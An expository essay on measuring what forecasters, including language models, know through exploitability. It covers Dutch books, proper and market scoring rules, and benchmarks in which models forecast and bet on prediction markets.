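# Exploitability as a Measure of What a Model Knows

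## Accuracy, calibration, coherence and exploitability

Exploitability is how much an opponent can win from a forecaster by betting at the forecaster's own probabilities. The forecaster may be a person, a weather service or a language model. People usually judge probabilities by comparing them with what happened. Accuracy measures how close the probabilities came to the outcomes, and calibration measures whether claims given a 70 percent probability come true about 70 percent of the time. Exploitability adds an opponent, so the result depends heavily on who the opponent is and what they know.

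The philosopher Frank Ramsey remarked in the 1920s that a person whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability could have "a book" made against him, meaning a set of bets on which he is bound to lose money overall. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti built a theory of probability around the same idea in the 1930s.

### Credences as prices

A credence p is the probability that a model gives for a claim. It can be read as the price of a contract that pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. A model with credence 0.7 in rain tomorrow should be ready to buy or sell this contract at 0.7, since either trade then has an expected value of zero. The buyer gains 1 − p if it rains and loses p if it doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general form of this bet, with a stake S and a "betting quotient" q. The buyer gains S − qS or loses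 qS, so when the stake is 1, the quotient is the price.

Suppose someone else puts the probability at r. If r is above p, they expect to gain r − p on each contract they buy. If r is below p, they expect to gain p − r on each contract they sell. Whether they actually profit depends on whose probability is more accurate, so their winnings can be evidence about the model.

### Accuracy

Three models forecast the weather for 100 days in a town where it rains on 50 of them. Model A gives rain a probability of 0.5 every day. Model B gives rain 0.9 on 50 of the days and 0.1 on the other 50, and it rains on 45 of the 0.9 days and 5 of the 0.1 days. Model C gives rain 0.6 every day and, when asked separately, also gives "no rain" 0.6.

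The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower is better. Model A misses by 0.5 every day and scores 0.25. Model B misses by 0.1 on ninety days and by 0.9 on ten, so it scores 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. Model C scores 0.26 on each of its two questions.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, so higher is better. With natural logarithms, A averages −0.69, B −0.33 and C −0.71. The two scores differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. If a model gives a probability of zero to something that then happens, the penalty is 1 under the Brier score and infinite under the log score. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open scores its users with the Brier score, and its rival Metaculus uses the log score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation*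 (2025).

Forecasters use these two formulas, and not just any measure of distance, because both are *proper*. As Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define it, a rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by issuing the distribution she believes in, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Suppose a forecaster believes q and reports p. Her expected penalty is

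$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

She can do nothing about the second term. The first disappears only when she reports p = q.

### Calibration

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) defines a forecaster as calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain, and likewise for every other forecast value. Models A and B are calibrated, but Model C is not, because half of the claims to which it assigns a probability of 0.6 come true.

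The test has a weakness, since A passes it. Dawid himself pointed out that a forecaster who always quotes the long-run frequency of rain will be calibrated, and that this alone doesn't make the forecasts good. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives a starker example, in which it rains on every odd day and never on an even day. One forecaster alternates between 100 percent and 0 percent, another always says 50 percent, and both are calibrated.

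To separate such forecasters, Foster and Hart use an old decomposition of the Brier score into two parts. Put all days with the same forecast into one bin. The calibration score is the average squared gap between a bin's label (the forecast) and the actual frequency of rain in that bin. The refinement score is the average variance of the weather inside the bins. The two add up to the Brier score:

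- Model A: 0 for calibration and 0.25 for refinement.
- Model B: 0 and 0.09.
- Model C: 0.01 and 0.25.

So A and B differ only in refinement, which is how well each model sorts the rainy days from the dry ones. Foster and Hart identify expertise with this sorting. Wrong labels are much easier to repair than poor sorting. In the town with alternating rain, a forecaster who gives 75 percent on odd days and 25 percent on even days has perfect bins with wrong labels (refinement 0, calibration 1/16). Anybody with a record of past forecasts can correct those labels without learning any meteorology.

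*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that the decomposition holds for every proper scoring rule, but its two halves, calibration and refinement, behave differently when the rule changes. A procedure that is calibrated under the Brier score is also calibrated under every bounded proper rule, whereas a ranking by refinement can change with the rule. Foster and Hart construct two perfectly calibrated sequences of forecasts, one of which does at least as well as the other under the Brier score but worse under another proper rule. If a forecast's refinement reflects the forecaster's knowledge, then calibrated forecasters can't all be ranked on a single scale by how much they know.

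### Coherence and the Dutch book

Anyone can detect Model C's defect before knowing whether it will rain. Its two credences add up to 1.2, but exactly one of the two claims will be true. An opponent can sell the model both contracts at 0.6 each, collect 1.2, and pay out 1 whether or not it rains, for a guaranteed profit of 0.20.

A set of bets like this, at the model's own prices and with a win for the opponent whatever happens, is a Dutch book. Credences are coherent if they agree with some probability distribution, and this is the same as there being no Dutch book against them. One half of that equivalence, the Dutch book theorem, comes with a recipe for each way of breaking the rules:

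- If a price is below 0 or above 1, the opponent buys at the negative price or sells at the excessive one.
- If a claim that must be true has a price below 1, the opponent buys it.
- If two claims exclude each other and the price of "one or the other" differs from the sum of their prices, the opponent buys whichever side is cheap and sells the dear one.

The last recipe guarantees a win against Model C, assuming the price of "rain or no rain" is 1. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, that no finite set of bets yields a sure win against prices that obey the axioms. Models A and B are therefore safe from any Dutch book.

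The difference barely affects the scores. C's Brier score is only 0.01 worse than A's, and a careless use of the log score would even put C ahead. C gave 0.6 to "rain" on the rainy days and 0.6 to "no rain" on the dry ones, so an examiner who looked up only the probability of the outcome that occurred would give C −0.51 every day, against −0.69 for A. The figure of −0.71 comes from scoring each of C's two answers as a separate forecast.

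### Two kinds of adversary

Call whoever bets against the model the adversary. Exploitability is then the most that an adversary from a stated class can win, under stated rules on stakes and settlement. For a set of claims with prices $p_i$ and outcomes $x_i$ (1 or 0), an adversary who buys $s_i$ contracts on each claim, with negative numbers for sales, wins

$$\sum_i s_i (x_i - p_i).$$

The definition assumes that the model must accept these bets and that the adversary picks the profitable side, but neither is guaranteed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that an incoherent agent can refuse to bet, and that a bookmaker who took the opposite side of every bet in a Dutch book would give the agent a sure gain. An adversary who bought both of C's contracts, for instance, would lose 0.20. Exploitability is the amount a competent opponent could take, so the model's actual losses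 may be smaller or zero.

An *arbitrageur* is an adversary who knows the model's prices and the logical relations between the claims, but nothing else about the world. The philosopher David Christensen's "clever bookie" likewise knows only the agent's credences. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani imagines a bookie with a "credence spreadsheet" that lists the agent's claims in one column and the credences in the next. The bookie needs no other information, because whether the agent is incoherent doesn't depend on the rest of the world. The arbitrageur picks the stakes that maximize its worst-case profit, which is 0.20 against C with one contract per claim, and zero against A and B.

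An *informed adversary* has more information than the model about whether the claims are true. An extreme example is a bettor who already knows tomorrow's weather and may trade one contract a day. Model A loses 0.50 to this bettor every day. Model B loses 0.10 on the ninety days when its forecast favors the actual outcome and 0.90 on the other ten, an average of 0.18.

| Model | Calibrated | Coherent | Brier score | Log score | Arbitrageur's sure win per day | Average win per contract for a bettor who knows the weather |
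|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | yes | yes | 0.09 | −0.33 | 0 | 0.18 |
| C | no | no | 0.26 | −0.71 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The last two columns are almost unrelated. The arbitrageur wins the same amount from A and B, although B knows far more about the weather. The bettor who knows the weather wins as much per contract from C as from A, since at a constant price of 0.6 the bettor gains 0.4 on rainy days and 0.6 on dry ones. A loss to an arbitrageur is a sign of inconsistency, while a loss to an informed adversary suggests that the adversary knows more.

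For calibrated models, the fully informed bettor's winnings are always double the Brier score, so they provide no additional information. At a calibrated price p, the bettor gains 1 − p in a share p of cases and p in the rest, for an average of 2p(1 − p). The Brier score of the same forecasts is p(1 − p). The figures for A and B match this ratio.

Model B can profit from A by buying at 0.5 whenever its own probability is 0.9 and selling at 0.5 whenever it is 0.1, which gains 0.40 a day on average. An adversary who knows only yesterday's weather can sometimes profit too. Dawid suggests testing a forecaster on days selected using only information available the day before, such as all days that follow a rainy day. If rain follows rain seven times in ten, a bettor who buys from A on those days earns an average of 0.20 per contract, even though A's overall record is perfectly calibrated. Listing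 the adversaries who can profit from a model therefore gives a rough list of the facts its prices don't reflect.

The certainty of a win is a poor way to tell the two adversaries apart, because somebody who knows that it will rain is also certain to win against A, even though A is coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry raises the same point as a difficulty for the converse theorem, because an agent who assigns a probability below one to a known truth is open to a sure loss. One remedy it discusses is to count only losses that don't depend on contingent facts. On that reading, a Dutch book is special because the bettor can derive the win from the prices and logic alone.

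### De Finetti's move from bets to scores

De Finetti at first measured belief by bets. A person states prices, a bookmaker decides which side of each bet to take, and the prices reveal the person's probabilities. In his later work he preferred a penalty based on the Brier score. Berkovitz collects his reasons in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*. The main one was that betting involves an opponent. De Finetti worried that either party might take advantage of a difference in information, competence or shrewdness. Betting then becomes a game in which a person may have reason to state prices that differ from her real probabilities. A scoring rule involves no opponent. He also thought the new method would improve psychological experiments, and he called the Brier score "a thoroughly concrete measure of success".

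A better-informed opponent can give a model a reason to misstate its credence. Suppose a model has credence 0.7 in rain tomorrow and must post a price p, between 0 and 1, for a contract that pays 1 if it rains. Its opponent already knows the weather and will buy or sell one contract, whichever is profitable. The model therefore loses 1 − p if it rains and p if it doesn't, so its expected loss is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p. This is lowest at p = 1, the price that would express certainty of rain.

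Rounding Model B's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to 1 and 0 would likewise reduce the informed bettor's average win, from 0.18 to 0.10. But the Brier score would worsen from 0.09 to 0.10, and the log score would fall to minus infinity. Training a model only to lose less to a fully informed bettor with a fixed stake would therefore teach it to overstate its confidence. The fixed stake causes this problem, and a market scoring rule avoids it by paying each trader the change in a proper score.

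De Finetti's new method kept the standard of coherence but defined it by penalties. Credences are incoherent if another set of credences for the same claims would receive a lower total penalty whatever happens. Model C's credences of 0.6 and 0.6 receive a penalty of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not it rains, while credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would receive 0.50. This guaranteed excess of 0.02 corresponds to the sure loss of 0.20 under the old method.

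The penalty can fail to detect incoherence, though. Berkovitz calculates that an agent with incoherent credences α in a claim and β in its negation should report α/(α + β) for the claim. If Model C did this, it would report 0.5 and 0.5, and nobody could distinguish it from Model A. Berkovitz concludes that neither scoring nor betting is adequate for measuring incoherent credences. Both methods can expose incoherence in the prices a model states, but neither guarantees that those are the prices the model had.

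### What a measure of exploitability must fix

An exploitability figure means little without a fixed elicitation method, adversary class, set of information available to the adversary, cap on stakes and settlement rule.

Elicitation is how an examiner obtains a credence from a model, including the wording, the answer format and any sampling of repeated answers. Berkovitz argues that de Finetti saw betting as a way to measure existing opinions, and a measurement can go wrong. He adds that people often have no opinion about an event until somebody invites them to bet on it, so the question helps create the credence in those cases. The format can also determine whether a model looks coherent. The Dutch book against C exists only because the examiner asked two questions. If the examiner had asked only for the chance of rain and found the other credence by subtraction, C would have looked coherent.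 An arbitrageur also has no sure profit against a model that is allowed to quote separate prices for buying and selling, say 0.4 and 0.6 for each claim.

The adversary class is the set of strategies the adversary can use, with limits on, for example, computing time or the number of bets. These limits matter most for claims of logic and mathematics. A price of 0.5 on an unproved theorem is incoherent if the theorem is true, but the Dutch book against it may require very complicated reasoning, and no general procedure can decide which sentences are logical truths. It seems harsh to call such a price a blunder. *Thoughts on logical Dutch book arguments* addresses this with a bookie who is as logically ignorant as the agent, and requires coherence only with the logical constraints that both already know.

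How much a model loses can depend on what the adversary knows, even when the prices and strategies stay the same. Model A loses nothing to an arbitrageur, 0.40 a day to Model B, and 0.50 a day to someone who has seen the weather. "A's exploitability" could mean any of these three amounts unless the adversary's information is specified.

Without a cap on stakes, an adversary can scale up any Dutch book to win an unlimited amount. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, solve this by treating each bet as an investment and dividing the sure loss by the money one side has put in escrow. The result depends on which side's money is used. Model C puts up 1.2 for its two contracts and its opponent puts up 0.8, so the sure loss of 0.20 is a sixth of the model's money or a quarter of the opponent's.

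The choice of cap can also change which model looks worse. *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models for Degrees of Incoherence* (1999), by the same three statisticians, compares two sets of prices for three outcomes of which exactly one will occur. One set is 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the other is 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, and both add up to 1.5. An opponent who sells one contract on each outcome gains 0.5 for certain in both cases. But as a share of the opponent's own money, the best sure profit is 1/3 against the equal prices and 3/7 against the unequal ones, where the opponent does better by selling contracts on only the first two outcomes.

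Settlement is how the winner of a bet is decided, whether by the observed outcome, by logic alone or by a judge. De Finetti assigned probabilities only to events that somebody can verify. Berkovitz explains that a bet on an unverifiable event never settles, so incoherent prices lose no more money than coherent ones. The arbitrageur's profit from C is 0.20 in either weather, so the parties can settle without observing the weather. An informed adversary, however, needs the truth to be established. Where a judge has to stand in for the truth, an adversary can also profit from the judge's mistakes, so the winnings depend on the judge as much as on the model.

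## What a better-informed trader earns under a market scoring rule

A model that has to sell one contract to a fully informed bettor loses least by overstating its confidence. A market scoring rule removes that incentive. The price rises as the trader buys, so each further contract costs more, and the trader's total winnings equal the improvement in a proper score.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed market scoring rules in the early 2000s. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes a market that always displays one set of probabilities, which anyone may replace. After the event, each trader collects the score of their new probabilities and pays the score of the ones they replaced. Because each trader pays the one before, the market's sponsor pays only the difference between the last score and the first, however many people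 traded.

To measure a model's exploitability, we can make the model the sponsor. Its credence p is the opening price, and the adversary is the only trader.

### How the logarithmic market maker works

The logarithmic version uses the log score multiplied by a constant b. It can also run as a shop that sells contracts, and Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, give the formulas. Suppose there are n possible outcomes, and traders hold $q_i$ contracts on outcome i, each of which pays 1 if that outcome happens. A cost function keeps track of the money that traders have paid in:

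$$C(q) = b \ln \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{q_j/b}.$$

A trader who changes the quantities from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The price of a very small further purchase is the slope of this function,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{q_i/b}}{\sum_j e^{q_j/b}}.$$

The prices are always positive and add up to 1, so nobody can profit from this market maker the way the arbitrageur profited from Model C.

Suppose the price of rain tomorrow is 0.6, b is 1, and the adversary's probability is 0.9. The odds of rain are 1.5 to 1 at the opening price and 9 to 1 at the adversary's probability. Each contract bought multiplies the odds by e, so the adversary buys ln 6, or about 1.79, contracts to raise them sixfold. The contracts cost ln 4, or about 1.39, an average of 0.77 each. The adversary gains 0.41 if it rains and loses the whole 1.39 if it doesn't.

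The constant b is the liquidity parameter. With b = 100, the same price change would take 179 contracts. Chen and Pennock call choosing b "more art than science" and note that a few trades make the price jump when b is small but barely move it when b is large.

The parameter b also limits the maker's loss. The maker loses the most when traders push the price of the true outcome to 1. If it opened with equal prices of 1/n, it loses b ln 1 − b ln(1/n) = b ln n, which is 0.69b for a yes-or-no claim. If the opening prices were unequal, it loses b ln(1/p), where p is the opening price of the outcome that occurs, so a maker who opened at 0.01 on something that happens can lose 4.6b. Any exploitability figure needs a cap on stakes, and b provides one as long as no outcome opens at a price of zero.

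### What the trader expects to earn

A trader who moves the price from p to r gains b ln(r/p) if the claim is true and b ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it is false. Both are just differences in log score. If r is the trader's own probability, the expected gain by the trader's own lights is

$$b\left[r \ln\frac{r}{p} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-p}\right] = b\,\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p).$$

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise. In the rain example it is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 1.386, or about 0.226. A trader who knows that it will rain pushes the price toward 1 and earns ln(1/0.6), about 0.511. Stopping at 0.99 would earn most of that, 0.501.

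A trader's actual average gain can differ from the gain the trader expects. If the actual chance of rain is t, the average gain is b[KL(t‖p) − KL(t‖r)], which is the error of the model's probability p minus the error of the trader's probability r, scaled by b. With b = 1 and an actual chance of 0.7, a trader who moves the price from 0.6 to 0.9 is right that 0.6 was too low but still loses 0.13 on average. Someone with the same opinion who bought a single contract at 0.6 would have made 0.10 on average.

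The model no longer gains by exaggerating. If it has credence 0.7, reports probability p, and faces a trader who knows the weather, its expected loss is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p) when b is 1. This is smallest at p = 0.7, because the log score is proper.

### Squared errors and growth rates

The same construction works with the Brier score. A trader who moves the price from p to r gains (p − x)² − (r − x)², where x is the outcome, and expects to gain (r − p)². The expected gain for the move from 0.6 to 0.9 is 0.09, and a trader who knows it will rain earns 0.16.

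Two people can make this bet without a market maker. In *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms*, Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014) designed a betting pool in which the payment between any two members is the difference between their squared errors, scaled by their stakes. This is equivalent to trading at the midpoint of their two probabilities, with more contracts the further apart the probabilities are. In *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, Aldous and Bruss (2020) analyze almost the same bet between friends, assuming that neither friend's probabilities are too high or too low on average. Each friend's average gain is then proportional to the other's error variance minus their own, whether or not the two make similar mistakes.

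The KL formula also appears in a problem that John Kelly of Bell Labs solved in 1956. A gambler who bets repeatedly and reinvests her winnings gets the fastest long-run growth by maximizing the expected logarithm of her wealth. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) shows that when both sides of a claim are for sale, she should put a share r of her money on "yes" and 1 − r on "no", whatever the price. At a price of 0.6 and with r = 0.9, her wealth grows by half if it rains and falls to a quarter if it doesn't. The expected logarithm of the factor by which her wealth changes is again 0.226, or about 25 percent growth per bet.

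She could reach the same position by betting 75 percent of her money on rain and keeping the rest. Betting everything would give a higher expected return each time, but she would lose all her money on the first dry day.

| Way of betting | Expected gain, price 0.6, own probability 0.9 | Gain if the trader knows the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| One contract at a fixed price | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Logarithmic market maker, b = 1 | 0.226 | 0.511 |
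| Squared-error market maker | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Kelly betting (growth in log wealth) | 0.226 | 0.511 |

### On a fixed set of questions, winnings are an accuracy gap

If the adversary has to trade on every question in a list and moves each price to its own probability, its total winnings are its total log score minus the model's, multiplied by b. In the town where it rains on half the days, Model B earns 0.37 a day trading against Model A, the difference between their average log scores of −0.33 and −0.69. A trader who knows the weather earns 0.69 a day from A and 0.33 from B, which are their average log scores with the sign reversed.

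An examiner who has both the model's and the trader's forecasts doesn't need a market, because subtracting the model's score from the trader's gives the trader's profit. Exploitability by a given informed trader is therefore a relative accuracy score, and it has the usual weaknesses of accuracy scores.

One weakness is that the gap reflects calibration as well as knowledge. In Foster and Hart's town, where it rains every other day, a trader who has only the record of past forecasts can move the mislabeled prices of 0.75 and 0.25 to 1 and 0, earning ln(1/0.75), or about 0.29, a day.

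Real markets offer similar opportunities. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) examines prices on Kalshi and Polymarket, two exchanges where people bet real money on events, and finds that political prices are often too close to 50 percent. A trader with no opinion about politics might profit, at least before fees, by betting that prices above 50 percent are too low and prices below it are too high.

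*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) scores an AI forecaster by the market price's Brier score minus the forecaster's own, which is what a trader would earn under the squared-error rule. It splits this profit, called the "Alpha Score," into a gain from sorting likely events from unlikely ones better than the market and a gain from being better calibrated. Foster and Hart identify the first gain with expertise.

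Another weakness is noise. By their calculation, an examiner needs about 350 settled questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true edge of 0.02 over the market. Halving the edge to 0.01 roughly quadruples the number of questions needed.

### When the trader can choose

The deflationary result holds only if the trader can't choose what to trade. Suppose a trader knows tomorrow's weather on ten days out of a hundred and uses the 50 percent base rate on the other 90. If it has to move Model B's price to its own probability every day, it loses about 0.37 on each of the 90 days when it knows less than B, or about 33 in total, and gains only about 3 on the ten days it knows. If it can skip those 90 days, it gains about 3 overall.

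So a trader with a far worse overall score can still exploit the model if the trader knows in advance where it has an advantage. Unlike an average score, exploitability identifies particular areas where the model is ignorant, even when the model is the better forecaster overall.

Outside a market scoring rule, profit also depends on how much the trader bets, and can rank forecasters in the wrong order. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a claim has a true probability of 0.6 and a market price of 0.5. One forecaster gives 0.45 and another gives 0.9. The first is closer to the truth and has the better expected Brier score (0.2625 against 0.33), but it sells a contract at 0.5 and loses 0.10 on average. The second buys a contract and gains 0.10 on average. Profit reverses the ranking because a fixed stake rewards only being on the correct side of the price.

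Under the logarithmic rule with b = 1, the first forecaster would lose 0.03 and the second 0.29, so the more accurate forecaster would lose less. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) generalizes this fix with a "proper" betting strategy that ties profit to accuracy in any prediction market. It reports that only this strategy reliably turned accuracy into profit across thousands of archived AI forecasts. The guarantee covers only expected profit, so an accurate forecaster can still lose money in a given month.

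**Choosing combinations of claims.** Suppose the model prices rain at 0.5 on Monday and 0.5 on Tuesday and treats the two days as independent. The trader agrees with both prices but knows that Tuesday's weather matches Monday's seven times in ten. The trader would earn nothing on either day's contract but can profit from the four combinations (rain on both days, rain on Monday only, and so on), which the model prices at 0.25 each. The trader raises the price of the two combinations in which the days match to 0.35 each, lowers the other two to 0.15 each, and expects to earn 0.08b. This profit comes from the model's ignorance of the connection between the days, which its prices for single days could not reveal.

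Offering combinations doesn't necessarily raise the model's maximum loss. The model can lose up to 2b ln 2 on two separate yes-or-no markets that open at 0.5, and up to b ln 4, the same amount, on a joint market over the four combinations. Hanson proves a more general version for expected cost. Under the log rule, a bet on Tuesday's rain given Monday's rain doesn't change the price of Monday's rain. Hanson shows that no other rule has this property when there are three or more outcomes.

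Keeping the prices of many combinations consistent can take an impractical amount of computing, and a market maker who approximates may post contradictory prices. A trader can profit from these without knowing anything about the weather. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, worried about a market maker "becoming a money pump" through such errors. Researchers have since used a logarithmic market maker to score the inconsistency of language models.

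### How a model can hide its ignorance

So far the model has had to quote one price and accept any trade at it. A human bookmaker wouldn't agree to that.

The simplest defense is a spread between the prices at which a model will buy and sell. The philosopher and statistician Peter Walley built a theory of imprecise probability around this idea in 1991. In his theory, a person's lower probability is the most she would pay for a contract, and her upper probability is the least she would sell it for. Between the two, she may decline to trade. If a model will buy at 0.4 and sell at 0.8, an adversary whose probability is 0.7 has no profitable bet. A model that buys only at 0 and sells only at 1 can never lose money, so its exploitability is zero, but its quotes carry no information.

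Wide spreads can be rational. In 1985, the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom explained why, using a model of a dealer who can't tell informed customers from uninformed ones. Suppose a contract is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. One customer in five knows which, and the others buy or sell at random. Of every ten buyers, on average two are informed and eight aren't, so the contract is worth 1 in six cases out of ten. The dealer therefore breaks even by selling at 0.6 and, by the same reasoning, buying at 0.4. At these prices, losing 0.4 to each of the two informed customers balances gaining an average of 0.1 from each of the other eight.

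The dealer faces adverse selection, because the customers most eager to trade are the ones the dealer should least want to trade with. The spread widens as the share of informed customers rises. When every customer is informed, the dealer bids 0 and asks 1, and trade stops. An exploitability test puts the model in roughly the same position, because the examiner chooses the adversary for its better information. If the model could set its own spread and took the test's design into account, it should decline to trade.

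Bookmakers should also quote a wider spread when they doubt their own accuracy. Aldous and Bruss work out the best spread for a bookmaker whose customers' opinions are distributed evenly up to 0.3 on either side of the true probability. A bookmaker who knows the true probability should quote 0.10 above and below it. If the bookmaker's own estimate has a typical error of 0.10, the quotes should be 0.20 above and below the estimate, and the expected profit falls by half. The width of a spread can therefore indicate how much the bookmaker knows, and a developer could make it a training target. But a wide spread may only reflect suspicion of the customers.

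Refusing individual bets works much like a spread. *Bets and updating* (Rischel, 2019) treats the offer of a bet as evidence, since a stranger who offers a large bet has probably done some research. Someone who updates too little on such offers will lose a lot of money. But immediately adopting the other side's odds and declining the bet makes a person hard to exploit but very easy to fool, because a manipulator can offer bets just to change their mind. Gwern, commenting on the post, adds that bookmakers face this tension, so they limit informed bettors to small amounts and use those bets to correct their odds.

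A logarithmic market maker limits its losses by moving the price after each bet. Once the adversary has moved the price from 0.6 to 0.9, it has earned 0.226b and has no further reason to trade. A language model that answers every query afresh would go back to 0.6 each time, and the adversary could collect the same amount repeatedly. A model that jumps to the adversary's price after a tiny bet loses almost nothing, as if b were close to zero, so the examiner has to choose b. The examiner also has to record the model's prices before the first bet, because otherwise the test partly measures what the model learned from the adversary.

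Traders can bluff a model that learns from their bets. Chen and Pennock point out that a trader who trades only once does best by reporting honestly. But a trader with several turns may first push the price the wrong way, wait for others to follow, and then profit by correcting the price.

### Language models as bettors

Several recent benchmarks let language models bet, or simulate bets based on their forecasts. These benchmarks reverse the roles, so the model is the trader and the market is the forecaster it tries to exploit. If accuracy and profit measured the same thing, ranking the models by either one should give the same order.

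The largest comparison is Prophet Arena, by Yang and colleagues, which collected forecasts on 1,367 Kalshi events that ended before October 11, 2025. About three quarters of the events were in sports. Every model received the same news summary and current market prices. The benchmark then simulated spending $1 on each contract, on the side the model's probability favored.

| Forecaster | Brier score (rank) | Average return per $1 (rank) |
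|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 0.184 (1) | 0.943 (6) |
| Market price | 0.187 (3) | 0.899 (10) |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 (6) | 0.864 (21) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 (10) | 0.982 (1) |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 (16) | 0.970 (2) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 (24) | 0.884 (14) |

Across all 23 models, the rank correlation between Brier score and return is only about 0.15, where 1 would mean identical rankings. DeepSeek-R1 had by far the worst Brier score but lost less money than Grok-4.

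Some of this disagreement is noise. The margin of error on Claude Opus 4.1's return is 0.093, which is wide enough to include the returns of half the other models. Some of it comes from the betting rule, which stakes a dollar whether the forecast differs from the market's by a little or a lot. No model broke even, but a forecaster that repeated the market's probabilities also lost 10 cents on the dollar, so a good part of the losses can't come from bad forecasts.

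Returns from trading on election forecasts depend heavily on the contest. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) scores poll-based forecasting models by the profit of an investor who trades on their probabilities. None of the models would have been profitable against Kalshi in the presidential contests, but one clearly would have been in the House districts, where the contracts were six days old and hardly anybody had traded them. An investor who believed Polymarket's prices would have made 73 cents per dollar against Kalshi on the national race and lost money on the governors' races. The 73-cent gain comes from a single election, so it is weak evidence that Polymarket's prices reflected more information.

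When models bet real money, their returns depend on still more factors. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days from January 2026. Each lost between 16.0 and 30.8 percent. For the last four weeks, the same models also traded on Polymarket, where they could search the whole exchange for markets instead of working from a set list. They lost an average of 1.1 percent there, compared with 22.6 percent on Kalshi over the same weeks. Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models chose better markets or Polymarket had more favorable prices.

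The individual results show that a return can reveal little about what a model knows. Grok 4.1 Fast had the worst record on Kalshi and the best of the six on Polymarket, where it made no trades. Grok 4.20 was right on 71.4 percent of its settled Polymarket positions and lost 1.85 percent, while GLM-4.7 was right on 10.5 percent and lost only 0.09 percent. Returns also depend on what the contracts cost, because an expensive contract earns less when the trader is right and loses more when the trader is wrong.

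Zhang and colleagues defend profit as a measure because it requires a model to be right where the crowd is wrong. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov object that profit depends on timing, bet size and appetite for risk as well as forecasting. Their Alpha Score also compares the model with the crowd but leaves out those other factors. Profit is the better measure of whether a model can trade, but Alpha Score seems better for measuring what it knows.

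### Do models take the bets their probabilities imply?

All of this assumes that a model would trade at the probability it states. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski et al., 2025) tested that assumption. The researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for probabilities on open Metaculus questions. Then they showed the models the market's probability and asked them to bet.

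No model bet on the side its own probability favored in more than 79 percent of cases, and the GPT models often did so in fewer than half. When the instructions called for Kelly-style betting, most models' bets were further from the right size than a bet of zero. Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to explain this, since most models could bet correctly on a coin toss. Their choices of side were also fairly consistent between the two betting goals the researchers tried.

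More charitably, the models may no longer have held the probabilities they first gave by the time they bet. Pal and colleagues told them that the market was fair and free of arbitrage, which a sensible bettor might take as a reason to trust the market's probability over its own. The models were also told to bet in line with their beliefs, so this doesn't fully excuse them. Still, the experiment can't fully distinguish a model that ignores its beliefs from one that has changed them.

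Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, avoid part of this problem by asking models for the probability of a medical diagnosis and for a decision in separate conversations that contain the same facts. If the stated probability sums up everything the model is using, its decision should provide no further information about whether the patient is ill. They found that the decisions did contain information that the stated probabilities left out, though only a small amount for the strongest models.

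This matters for measuring exploitability because an adversary who trades against a model's stated probabilities may be profiting from a poor report of what the model knows. Bet sizes might recover some of the information those probabilities leave out. In a small pilot reported in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), three models bet a fictional currency on whether other models would answer math questions correctly. Every bet was at even odds, so the models expressed their confidence entirely through the size of their bets. The bettors were right on 74 percent of their smallest bets and on 168 of their 170 largest.

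## Dutch-book tests of language models

An arbitrageur's profit does not depend on the outcome, so an examiner can calculate it as soon as the model has answered. The examiner can therefore test forecasts for 2036, or answers to questions that nobody will ever settle.

### Answers that nobody can grade

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) is about evaluating systems that are better than people at a task. People can't mark such a system's individual answers, but they may still know how the right answers must relate to each other. For example, a football team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a model should give the team at least as high a probability of surviving as of winning. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

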